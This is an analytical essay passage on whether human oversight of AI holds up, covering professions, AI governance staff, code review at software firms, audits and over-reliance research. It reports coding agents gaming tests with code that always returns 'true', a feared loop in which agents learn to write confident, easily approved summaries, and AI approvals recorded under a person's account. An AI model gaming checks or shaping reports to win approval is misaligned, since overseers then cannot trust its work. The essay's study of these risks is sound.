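A profession's self-interest protects the requirement for a human signature more reliably than it protects careful checking. A radiologist keeps her job if the law requires her name on every reading, whether she spends ten minutes on a scan or ten seconds. One sign that a profession values the checking itself is that it also supports checks that don't require its own members' labour. The AMA does this to some extent. Its June policies call for regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use, including after major changes to a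 model or its training data.

Another sign is whether the profession would accept evidence that a tool can work without it. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework under which AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). That is hard to reconcile with its refusal to let AI hold a licence, unless the authority AI can earn always falls short of a doctor's. Legislators may decide the matter anyway. Utah has run a pilot of autonomous prescribing, which the AMA's chief executive addressed in an opinion article mentioned in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026). A profession's power to discipline its members comes from licensing law, and a state that changes the law can move some of the work outside the profession.

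### Newsrooms: a profession without licences

Journalists have training, codes and a strong sense of professional identity, but in most democracies anyone may report the news. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 journalists, editors and innovation managers at Dutch news organizations between May and August 2023. The interviewees were testing AI tools and writing guidelines under which people would supervise the tools. One editor called the guidelines a "living document" that might look different in six months. Staff also brought data scientists into the newsroom to explain the tools, formed small groups to write prompts, and gave the IT department a list of what they wanted AI to do.

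Journalists limit AI to a supporting role and keep their authority by becoming its supervisors, which Dodds and colleagues call "controlled change". One technology journalist objected to having AI summarise a 30-page report: "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents." He was protecting both the quality of the article and his job. Another interviewee expected some stories to soon carry a note saying a person had written them, which would make human involvement a selling point.

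The study gives good evidence of how journalists justified oversight, but less evidence that professional standards caused it. The researchers used professional authority as their framework from the start, so they were likely to interpret the answers in those terms. They interviewed thirteen people, too few to represent a whole country's newsrooms. Four of the nine organizations were the publisher DPG Media and three of its newspapers, which may have the same rules because they share an owner. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average and took place within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers didn't observe whether editors later checked AI output as carefully as they said they would.

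A later study from Norway suggests that the rule lasted but that some managers were becoming more tolerant of errors. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) covers four newsrooms around the 2025 parliamentary election. All four had trained their staff extensively and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. The AI manager at the newspaper Dagbladet trusted the profession to do the rest and said "source criticism should be part of the spinal cord". But he and his counterpart at the newspaper VG also thought their organizations should accept more mistakes while they experimented. The manager at the broadcaster TV2 was stricter. All four newsrooms had the same written rule, but no licensing body could stop each one from setting its own tolerance for errors.

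### The new occupation of AI governance

More companies now employ people to govern AI, and these staff could carry human oversight from one employer to another, as radiologists do. Their credentials are new. The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, began offering its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on AI, AI law and risk management, and need no experience in the field. In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors, added a credential in AI auditing for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. These credentials give people in different companies a shared vocabulary, but employers can hire people without one, and losing one doesn't bar a person from the work.

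Organizations can be certified too. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks whether the organization has policies, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. The standard's guidance includes measures such as having human reviewers check an AI system's output, with the authority to override it. But each organization decides which of the standard's listed controls it needs based on its own risk assessment, and it may omit a control if it justifies doing so. The standard doesn't set a minimum review time per case or specify what share of decisions a person must review.

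The number of certified organizations is a poor measure of human oversight because a certificate covers the management system within a scope that the organization chooses. Amazon's cloud business, an early holder, obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four named AI services, not for all of the company's AI work. Demand from customers probably spreads the certificate as much as professional conviction does, because suppliers can show it to corporate buyers who ask about AI risks.

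The best evidence on what in-house staff can achieve predates these credentials. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Most were engineers or product managers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The interviews covered fairness, harmful content and similar problems more than human oversight, but they show how much power such staff have to get their companies to follow any standard.

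The ethics staff were fairly good at setting up procedures. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to go through an ethics review before release, alongside existing reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Some ethics teams had started with optional reviews and made them compulsory once they had senior managers' support. The staff also built tests into the software that engineers already used, so a fairness measure appeared next to the business figures.

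Product teams let ethics staff measure problems but often resisted fixing them. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature because it thought customers would find it exciting, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. An applied scientist assigned to another major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though that company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures.

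Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that persuaded product teams: legal risk, better product quality and an immediate public crisis. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who said that regulation required a change could override any amount of disagreement from executives. A product manager said there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if there was no legal risk soon and the work hurt the product. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", which covers compliance and product quality but little else.

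This makes AI governance staff look less like an independent source of normative pressure. They mostly bring pressure from regulators and customers into the company, and their influence can shrink when that pressure does. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI probably weakened the best argument some of them had. Their jobs are also insecure. Several interviewees lost theirs before or after taking part, and one company laid off a senior ethics employee and left some of the work to a volunteer.

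These findings have limitations. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals, and they didn't interview the product teams, who might have described the same disputes as reasonable trade-offs. They also excluded legal and policy staff, who may have more power. Companies have had to respond to new laws since 2023, so AI governance teams may now have more influence. But some participants didn't want the final say, because they thought product managers were the right people to weigh ethics against usefulness and cost. In Abbott's terms, they had accepted an advisory role in another occupation's territory, without the power a radiologist has to withhold a signature that the hospital needs.

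### Why software engineering is different

Software engineers also have a code of ethics, adopted in 1999 by two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and properly tested, but an engineer who ignores the code can keep working as a programmer.

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a US national exam followed in 2013. The exam's organisers dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers got one, and employers then had little reason to ask for it.

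| Occupation | What the person is expected to do | Who can punish a breach | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Exercise clinical judgment over AI output | State board, court, hospital | Licence, damages, job |
| Lawyer | Verify AI output to suit the tool and task | Court, state disciplinary body | Licence, fines, the case |
| Journalist | Check AI content before publication | Employer; in some countries a press council can criticise | Job, reputation |
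| AI governance specialist | Identify risks and advise on controls | Employer, certifying body | Job, certificate |
| Software engineer | Approve only software believed to be safe | Employer | Job |

An engineer who refuses to approve AI-written code without reading it therefore has little protection. Her manager can assign the approval to a colleague who cares less and who faces no penalty except what the manager might impose. Engineers do have strong customs, including code review, in which one engineer checks another's changes before they go into the product. They learn the practice on the job and take it with them when they change employers. But the companies that taught them to review code can stop requiring it, and engineers who leave those companies can spread the habit of skipping review just as easily.

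## Do organizations copy the leaders that remove human review?

Some software companies have begun to drop human code review. In February 2026 StrongDM, which sells security software, announced that people on its AI team must not review code. By October Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was accepting low-risk changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, without human approval. Other software companies have relaxed their rules too. These companies may be copying one another, but they may also be responding separately to the same pressure, since AI agents had flooded many of them with code at about the same time.

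### Copying the majority, the admired or the successful

Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner studied imitation through a single decision, a company's choice of investment bank to advise it on buying another company. Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, an early version of their study, covers 539 acquisitions from 1988 to 1993 and distinguishes three modes of copying:

- Frequency imitation means doing what most others do.
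- Trait imitation means copying organizations with particular features, such as general success.
- Outcome imitation means copying what seems to have worked for others, such as hiring a bank whose earlier clients paid low prices for their acquisitions.

*Corporations Learn from Each Other* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports that companies copied the majority, copied admired firms, and learned from other companies' results, each independently of the others. They learned from results only when those results were very clear. Uncertainty strengthened copying of the majority and some copying of admired firms, but not learning from results. Companies sometimes hired banks whose clients had paid high prices, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

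The study is only an analogy for AI, but a software company deciding whether a person must review AI-written code can likewise copy what most companies do, what admired companies do, or what has worked. Most companies still review such code, but some of the most admired ones review less of it, and the results are hard to see. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach the live product, and 24% said they track no code review measures at all. Other companies can't learn much from organizations that don't know their own results.

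The results that become public are mostly good. Suppose 100 companies stop reviewing code and 20 of them do well. If 15 of those 20 write about it, but only 4 of the other 80 do, readers will find 19 accounts, 15 of them successes. The practice will seem to have worked 79% of the time, when it worked 20% of the time.

Struggling companies may be the most receptive to such stories. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models firms that respond to perceived failure by imitating their most successful peers. In its simulations, this behaviour produced waves of adoption and abandonment even when the practice was worthless. AI vendors supply plenty of success stories. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development, says the organizations "generating the most value" have rebuilt their process around AI agents while keeping humans in the loop. That may be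 true, but a manager can't learn from this claim how many organizations rebuilt their process and gained nothing.

### How a colleague's approval became audit evidence

Programmers have checked one another's work for decades. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a small group met to go through code. GitHub, a site where teams store and share code, later popularised a lighter version. An engineer proposes changes to the shared code in a pull request, a colleague reads and approves them, and someone then merges them into the main version. Teams can set GitHub to block a merge until somebody other than the author has approved the changes.

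Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that human code review worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Reviewers kept pace without anyone planning for it, and they learned how the product fitted together by reviewing. AI agents write code far faster than anyone can read it.

Code review also became part of security audits. Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how the supplier protects their data. One criterion, CC8.1, is that a company authorizes, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that this does not require a second person to review each change. Companies offered a colleague's approval as evidence because GitHub records it automatically, which made it easy to show. Unleash's *Streamlining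 Change Management for SOC 2 Compliance* adds that small teams can rely on notifications and logs when they can't separate duties strictly. The audited companies largely chose how to comply, as employers did with grievance procedures.

They can therefore propose a different form, but it isn't clear what auditors will accept. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, the company's account from May 2026, says that a process without human review of most changes is compatible with SOC 2. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance software firm Vanta, a practitioner considering the same step asked whether anyone had passed an audit that way and how to stop the software from flagging automated merges as failures. The criterion seems to leave room for approval by AI if a company describes its controls honestly, but auditors don't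 appear to have settled on a common view.

An auditor may also not notice that an AI gave the approval. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into its main code, apart from those by an automated updating tool, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an AI agent from Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision and others rested on the agent's judgment, but Manji kept no record of which were which. GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by Manji.

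Manji expects an auditor to read them that way too, and proposes that companies disclose such arrangements and keep proof that a person made each decision. Bashi hadn't yet tried this with an auditor. Bashi is one small company studying itself, so the 27% can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. But its case shows that an approval from a person's account is no longer good evidence that a person approved the change.

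### StrongDM's rule against reviewing code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) described how a three-person team at StrongDM had worked since July 2025. Two of the team's rules were "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People wrote the specifications, and AI agents wrote and tested the code until it met them.

The team soon found that the agents cheated. An agent might pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true". So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would do with the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code to hide them from the agents. An AI model then estimated the share of attempts that would have satisfied the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing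 the real services.

People still had command over use, since they decided what the software should do and what counted as success, but no one had to approve individual changes. The main risk is that the models writing the code and the models judging it make the same mistakes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises this objection and adds that no audit method covers software produced this way. Neither it nor McCarthy reports how often StrongDM's software failed, so it's hard to tell how serious the problem was in practice.

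StrongDM is also expensive to copy. McCarthy suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI had room for improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who visited the team, put this at about $20,000 a month per engineer in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* and found the approach much less interesting at that price. The team also started from scratch, so it had no old code that only a few long-serving employees understood.

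Osmani gives a similar warning about copying Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, merges about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans and has an automated check before each merge. A large team that copied only the lack of review would take on the risks without the conditions that make them bearable. This is the usual danger of trait imitation, because outsiders can see what an admired organization does more easily than why it works there.

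### Anthropic's review by risk

Anthropic's public position changed within about seven months. In March 2026 it released Code Review, a tool in which several AI agents look for bugs in a pull request and check the findings. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool. Some of the 84% that had received none surely needed none, but human review had probably been fairly light even before AI began to replace it.

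In August, Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* still described engineers as "owning final approval", although Claude was writing about 80% of the company's merged code. In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, by Wang, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt (2026), described a process in which some changes need no human approval.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Before it opens a pull request, it runs tests, and a second agent reviews the changes without having seen the first agent's work. Automated tests, an AI review and a separate AI security review follow, and each can block the merge. An AI classifier then judges how risky the change is and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's employees use a new feature before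 customers do, and the team can switch it off or undo a change quickly if something breaks.

The main argument for this approach is the volume of code changes. In Anthropic's main code repository, which doesn't include Claude Code, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours. The Claude Code team therefore aims for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

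From June to September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it seems. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. Splitting one change into three also lowers the share, even if the same bug gets through. The share excludes faulty changes that the team repaired instead of reverting, as it sometimes does, and security flaws that nobody has noticed. The AI models may also have improved over the summer. Without a comparable team that kept human review, it's impossible to say how much the new process contributed.

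If the author is the only person involved, the team also loses an independent view. Greiler makes this point in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* about developers who direct an agent and then check its work themselves. A colleague is more likely than the person who requested the change to ask whether it was a good idea.

Code review also spreads knowledge of the product through a team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody has a complete picture of the code any more. That gap in knowledge could make it harder to return to human review later.

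In November Anthropic began selling the process as a set of agents that review pull requests, fix problems and approve the changes that a customer's policy lets them approve (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). The announcement cited the Claude Code team's figures on merges and reverts. Anthropic is therefore both an admired company that others might copy and a supplier that earns money when they do. But Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode that only shows what the AI would have decided, and that it warns the service may miss bugs and security flaws.

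### Who followed

Several companies now do something similar, but few seem to have copied StrongDM's total ban. Mirage stopped requiring human review of most pull requests. Its output of code changes, adjusted for headcount, had risen 146% in a year, and it named human review as the one remaining problem. It published this five months before the Claude Code team described its process, so it can't have copied that description.

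CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, also ships most of its low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company counts the defects each engineer introduces. If someone ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their work until their record improves. This rule makes authors partly responsible again, and CodeRabbit seems to have devised it rather than copied it.

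Other organizations have kept human approval. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a bot that reads every pull request first and can request changes but never approves one. Anthropic had roughly the same arrangement in March.

In these cases, companies facing the same problem seem to be arriving at similar answers, especially sorting changes by risk. Showing imitation would require dated policy texts, which the accounts these three companies chose to write can't provide. Two of the companies also sell software to engineering teams, so they have reasons to look up to date.

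### Deciding to stop and failing to keep up

A company can also end up with less human review without choosing it. Osmani reports data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work and followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%, and median review time rose by 441.5%. Osmani argues that "nobody chose it", because reviewers couldn't keep pace and unread code became normal.

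That is plausible, but the figure can't prove it. A merge record shows that nobody reviewed the change, but not whether a policy allowed this. The 31.3% is also a relative increase, given without a starting point. If it refers to the share of merges that went unreviewed, it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 53%. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, part of the rise is due to developers merging more.

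LeadDev's survey is consistent with reviewers being overloaded. Some 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. In the survey's best-known result, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Many organizations evidently do both, so the 47% doesn't measure how many have removed human review.

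The 82% probably overstates how much scrutiny the code receives, since 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs. LeadDev's survey also had a small sample of 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and benefits from the message that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

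VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers about their plans. Plumb (2026) compares two rounds of the survey in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The figures below cover only organizations that use autonomous AI agents.

| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes to live systems without human review, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
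| Already allow such changes | – | 32% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Allow or are building towards it, among final purchasing decision-makers only | 88% | 61% |

A dash marks a figure that Plumb doesn't give. The 56% includes companies that had only made plans, so most organizations were not yet letting agents change live systems without review. Even the 32% covers only specific low-risk agents or changes.

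The fall from 75% to 56% suggests that companies were not simply rushing to copy the leaders, but it's doubtful that so many changed their plans in one month. The two rounds reached different groups of self-selected readers, and only about 118 of the 140 respondents in August worked at organizations with autonomous agents. VentureBeat found a similar drop among senior buyers, so a change in respondents' seniority probably doesn't explain the fall, but the groups could have differed in other ways, such as industry or experience with AI. A test of statistical significance doesn't help much because it assumes random samples.

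If companies did become more cautious, they may have been learning from their own failures rather than copying anyone. Among organizations that test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The timing also does not fit the main success stories, since StrongDM had published its rules six months earlier.

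It matters whether a company decided to stop reviewing code or fell behind on reviews. StrongDM and the Claude Code team built other checks before they reduced human review, and the Claude Code team watches its revert rate so that it can change course. A company that fell behind may still have a policy that requires review, and no plan for replacing that review. A new policy won't help unless the company also hires reviewers, limits how much code its agents produce, or decides which changes can safely go unread.

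The two routes also spread differently. Other companies can copy an announced decision, but few companies announce that their reviewers have fallen behind. Reviewers can still fall behind across a field if every company adopts the same coding agents in the same year.

### Klarna's partial retreat

The Swedish payments company Klarna is an example of an admired company that reversed part of its decision. In February 2024 it announced that the AI customer service assistant it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In its first month the assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and Klarna said it resolved problems in under two minutes instead of eleven. Haunschild and Miner would expect other companies to act on such unusually clear results.

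In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Any company that copied Klarna's approach in the preceding fifteen months did so on the basis of good news about speed and savings, which are easier to measure than the quality of a conversation.

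Klarna didn't go back to its old model, though. In November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. It entered 2026 with more automation than in 2024 and a firmer promise that customers could speak to a person. A manager who copied Klarna based on either the original success story or the later headlines about a retreat would have missed that it kept the AI and gave customers a way to bypass it.

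### When the vendor sets the default

Organizations can also become alike by using the same tools, even if they don't watch one another. *Algorithmic isomorphism* (2025), a working paper from the Esade business school, makes a strong version of this claim. It defines the term as a process in which deep learning algorithms, rather than people, determine the forms that organizations take. The argument is theoretical, and the paper presents no data.

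Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, explain more concretely how this might happen. An AI tool learns from the data of all its users and chooses what is most likely to suit the average user. If it makes decisions inside thousands of organizations, those organizations drift towards the same practices, even if none is imitating a rival or obeying a regulator. For example, an email program suggests "I hope this finds you well" to everyone who types "I hope", and people's emails become more alike. They call this "endogenous" because the change begins inside the organization, whereas law, copying and professional standards act on it from outside.

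Human oversight of coding agents is converging in a simpler way, through default settings. In early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and warns of the same inattention that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. But it gave Anthropic a reason to build auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides instead.

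According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. A small company on the Team plan could then switch from human approval of individual actions to approval by a classifier without discussing the change, and its written policy might still promise a human in the loop. Many other companies would have changed on the same day without copying one another.

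Researchers could also test whether the default affects oversight, because the change didn't apply to Anthropic's Enterprise plan. If oversight fell sharply in August at companies on the Team plan but not at similar companies on the Enterprise plan, the new default would be the most likely cause. Larger companies have more compliance staff, so researchers would need to compare how oversight changed within each company, not just which group had more of it.

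A vendor can also change what an existing rule does. Many teams set GitHub to require one approval before a merge at a time when that approval normally came from a colleague. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can now submit approvals that count, as Manji notes, and so can Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the instructions for the approval part of its new service, warns customers about this and several other ways a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. For example, a policy may require one approval, which the author supplies. If a policy requires none and an AI agent wrote the code, no person may have seen the change.

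Defaults can protect human review as well as remove it. The example policy in the same instructions requires two people on every change, one of whom can be the author. It does not let Claude approve anything, and it starts in the mode that reports decisions without enforcing them. A busy engineer who pasted it in and later switched on enforcement would give the company a two-person rule. It's an exaggeration to say that algorithms rather than people are shaping these organizations, because people at the vendor wrote the example and people at the customer can edit it. But a handful of employees at Anthropic or GitHub can now change how often engineers at thousands of other companies have to look at what an AI has done.

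## When is human oversight only a ritual, and can a ritual become real?

A small company whose coding tool stopped asking for approval in August 2026 may still have a written policy that a person approves every action. Another company may follow the same policy exactly, with an engineer who opens every request, and still miss nearly every fault. Neither gets much protection from its policy, but the first company should start following the policy, while the second should change it.

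### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, gave these problems separate names. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization doesn't carry out its policy. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy but doesn't achieve the aim. They argued that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling and overlooked means–ends decoupling, which they thought was more common and more harmful.

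The standard example of policy–practice decoupling is the share buyback, in which a company buys its own shares, which returns money to its shareholders. Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied large US corporations under outside pressure to adopt buyback programmes and found that some announced programmes but didn't buy the shares. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reports that this was more likely where top executives had power over the board, had done something similar before, or had social ties to companies that had. Companies can therefore copy the habit of not carrying out a policy as well as the policy itself.

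In an earlier study, Westphal and Zajac (1998) found that companies' share prices rose when they adopted a practice that people regarded as legitimate, whether or not they implemented it. These findings are only analogies for AI, but the temptation to announce a practice without implementing it is probably stronger with human oversight, because patients can't find out how long a radiologist looked at their scans, whereas investors can eventually count how many shares a company bought back.

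Organizations don't always decouple policy from practice deliberately. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordinating, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or unplanned. A hospital group might write a sincere policy on reviewing AI readings, leave staffing to each department, and find that several reviewers don't have time to do the reviews.

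Means–ends decoupling is most likely when it is hard to tell what works. A university can diligently monitor the quality of its teaching using measures that reveal little about it. Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to become more complex, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. A hospital in this position might revise its review policy every year and have its radiologists spend more time documenting reviews without ever learning whether the reviews prevent injuries.

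### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, the health insurer whose doctors signed refusals in batches, seems to be a case of policy–practice decoupling, though the company disputes this. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds a claim, two months of refusals took its doctors about 100 hours. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director refused 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had spent 160 hours that month solely on refusals, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

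Cigna seems to have chosen this arrangement deliberately. A former official who helped to design it told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers said it was fine.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, gives both sides' positions. The patients say that Cigna promised decisions by doctors but had doctors rubber-stamp batches of refusals without evaluating each claim. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that its software sent doctors only the claims that didn't meet its coverage policies, that the doctors could review the diagnosis code and other basic information before signing, and that they would overturn a refusal on appeal if the patient showed that the treatment was necessary.

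The two sides disagree about what the doctor's signature was for. If a diagnosis code is enough to show that a plan doesn't cover a test, a doctor has little to add and the signature is a formality. If the patient's history could justify the test, the decision needed a doctor's judgment, and the doctor signed without making one.

The court hasn't settled this. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves but gave them a chance to amend it, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. They chose not to. The judge let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had competed unfairly under California law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint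 Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was then set for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals.

The patients' lawyers took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica's article. A patient who received a refusal letter could not tell how long the doctor had spent on the claim, so without the article there might have been no case.

### Policies that ask too much of reviewers

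*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that they all rest on the unsupported assumption that people can do the checking. The research he reviewed suggests that people often can't. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

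Green's second criticism is that these policies can make a faulty system easier to adopt. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest families for fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. This sounds reasonable, so the agency gets its software, even though the caseworker can't tell which flags are wrong. Without the promise of human oversight, the agency might have had to fix the software or give it up.

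Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies. But it could keep them from using software that makes fewer mistakes than their current staff, since nobody asks for similar evidence about a caseworker working alone. A fair version of the rule would have agencies compare the software and its reviewer with the existing process.

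### What experiments show about over-reliance

Three newer experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), support Green's doubts. The 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

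In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people asked it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the intuitive ones, which some people would have given anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the groups.

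These results also show that a tool can be useful even when human oversight of it is weak. If people's accuracy stayed at 71.0% and 31.5%, access to the chatbot would raise their overall score whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. But an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's errors, and when the chatbot was wrong, people who had it did worse than people who didn't.

More time doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from following a chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. The limit made people less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers at similar rates, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it.

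In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The researchers introduced the payment and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped more. Most real reviewers get neither. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading may not hear about it for months, if ever.

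The participants were solving puzzles for small sums, and nobody had made them responsible for the chatbot. Professional reviewers know their subject better and have more to lose. But they work for hours at a time with tools that are usually right, which makes it harder to stay alert. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why a reviewer might accept a wrong answer than of how often radiologists or lawyers do.

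### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents also makes people worse at it over time. They build on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It argues that an operator who rarely does the work loses practice, and then has to take over in the cases the machine can't handle.

AI agents produce more plans, tool calls and reports than reviewers can read. Reviewers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their approvals may then go back to the developer as a sign that the agent did well. If the developer trains the agent on these approvals, the agent could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work is good.

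This position paper presents no new data, and some steps in its argument have more support than others. There is some direct evidence of skill loss from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before they started using AI to 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

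They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of its whole plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people won't adapt. The stronger reason for concern is that the remedies reduce the savings that led the organization to buy the AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

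### Sixty-three seconds a case

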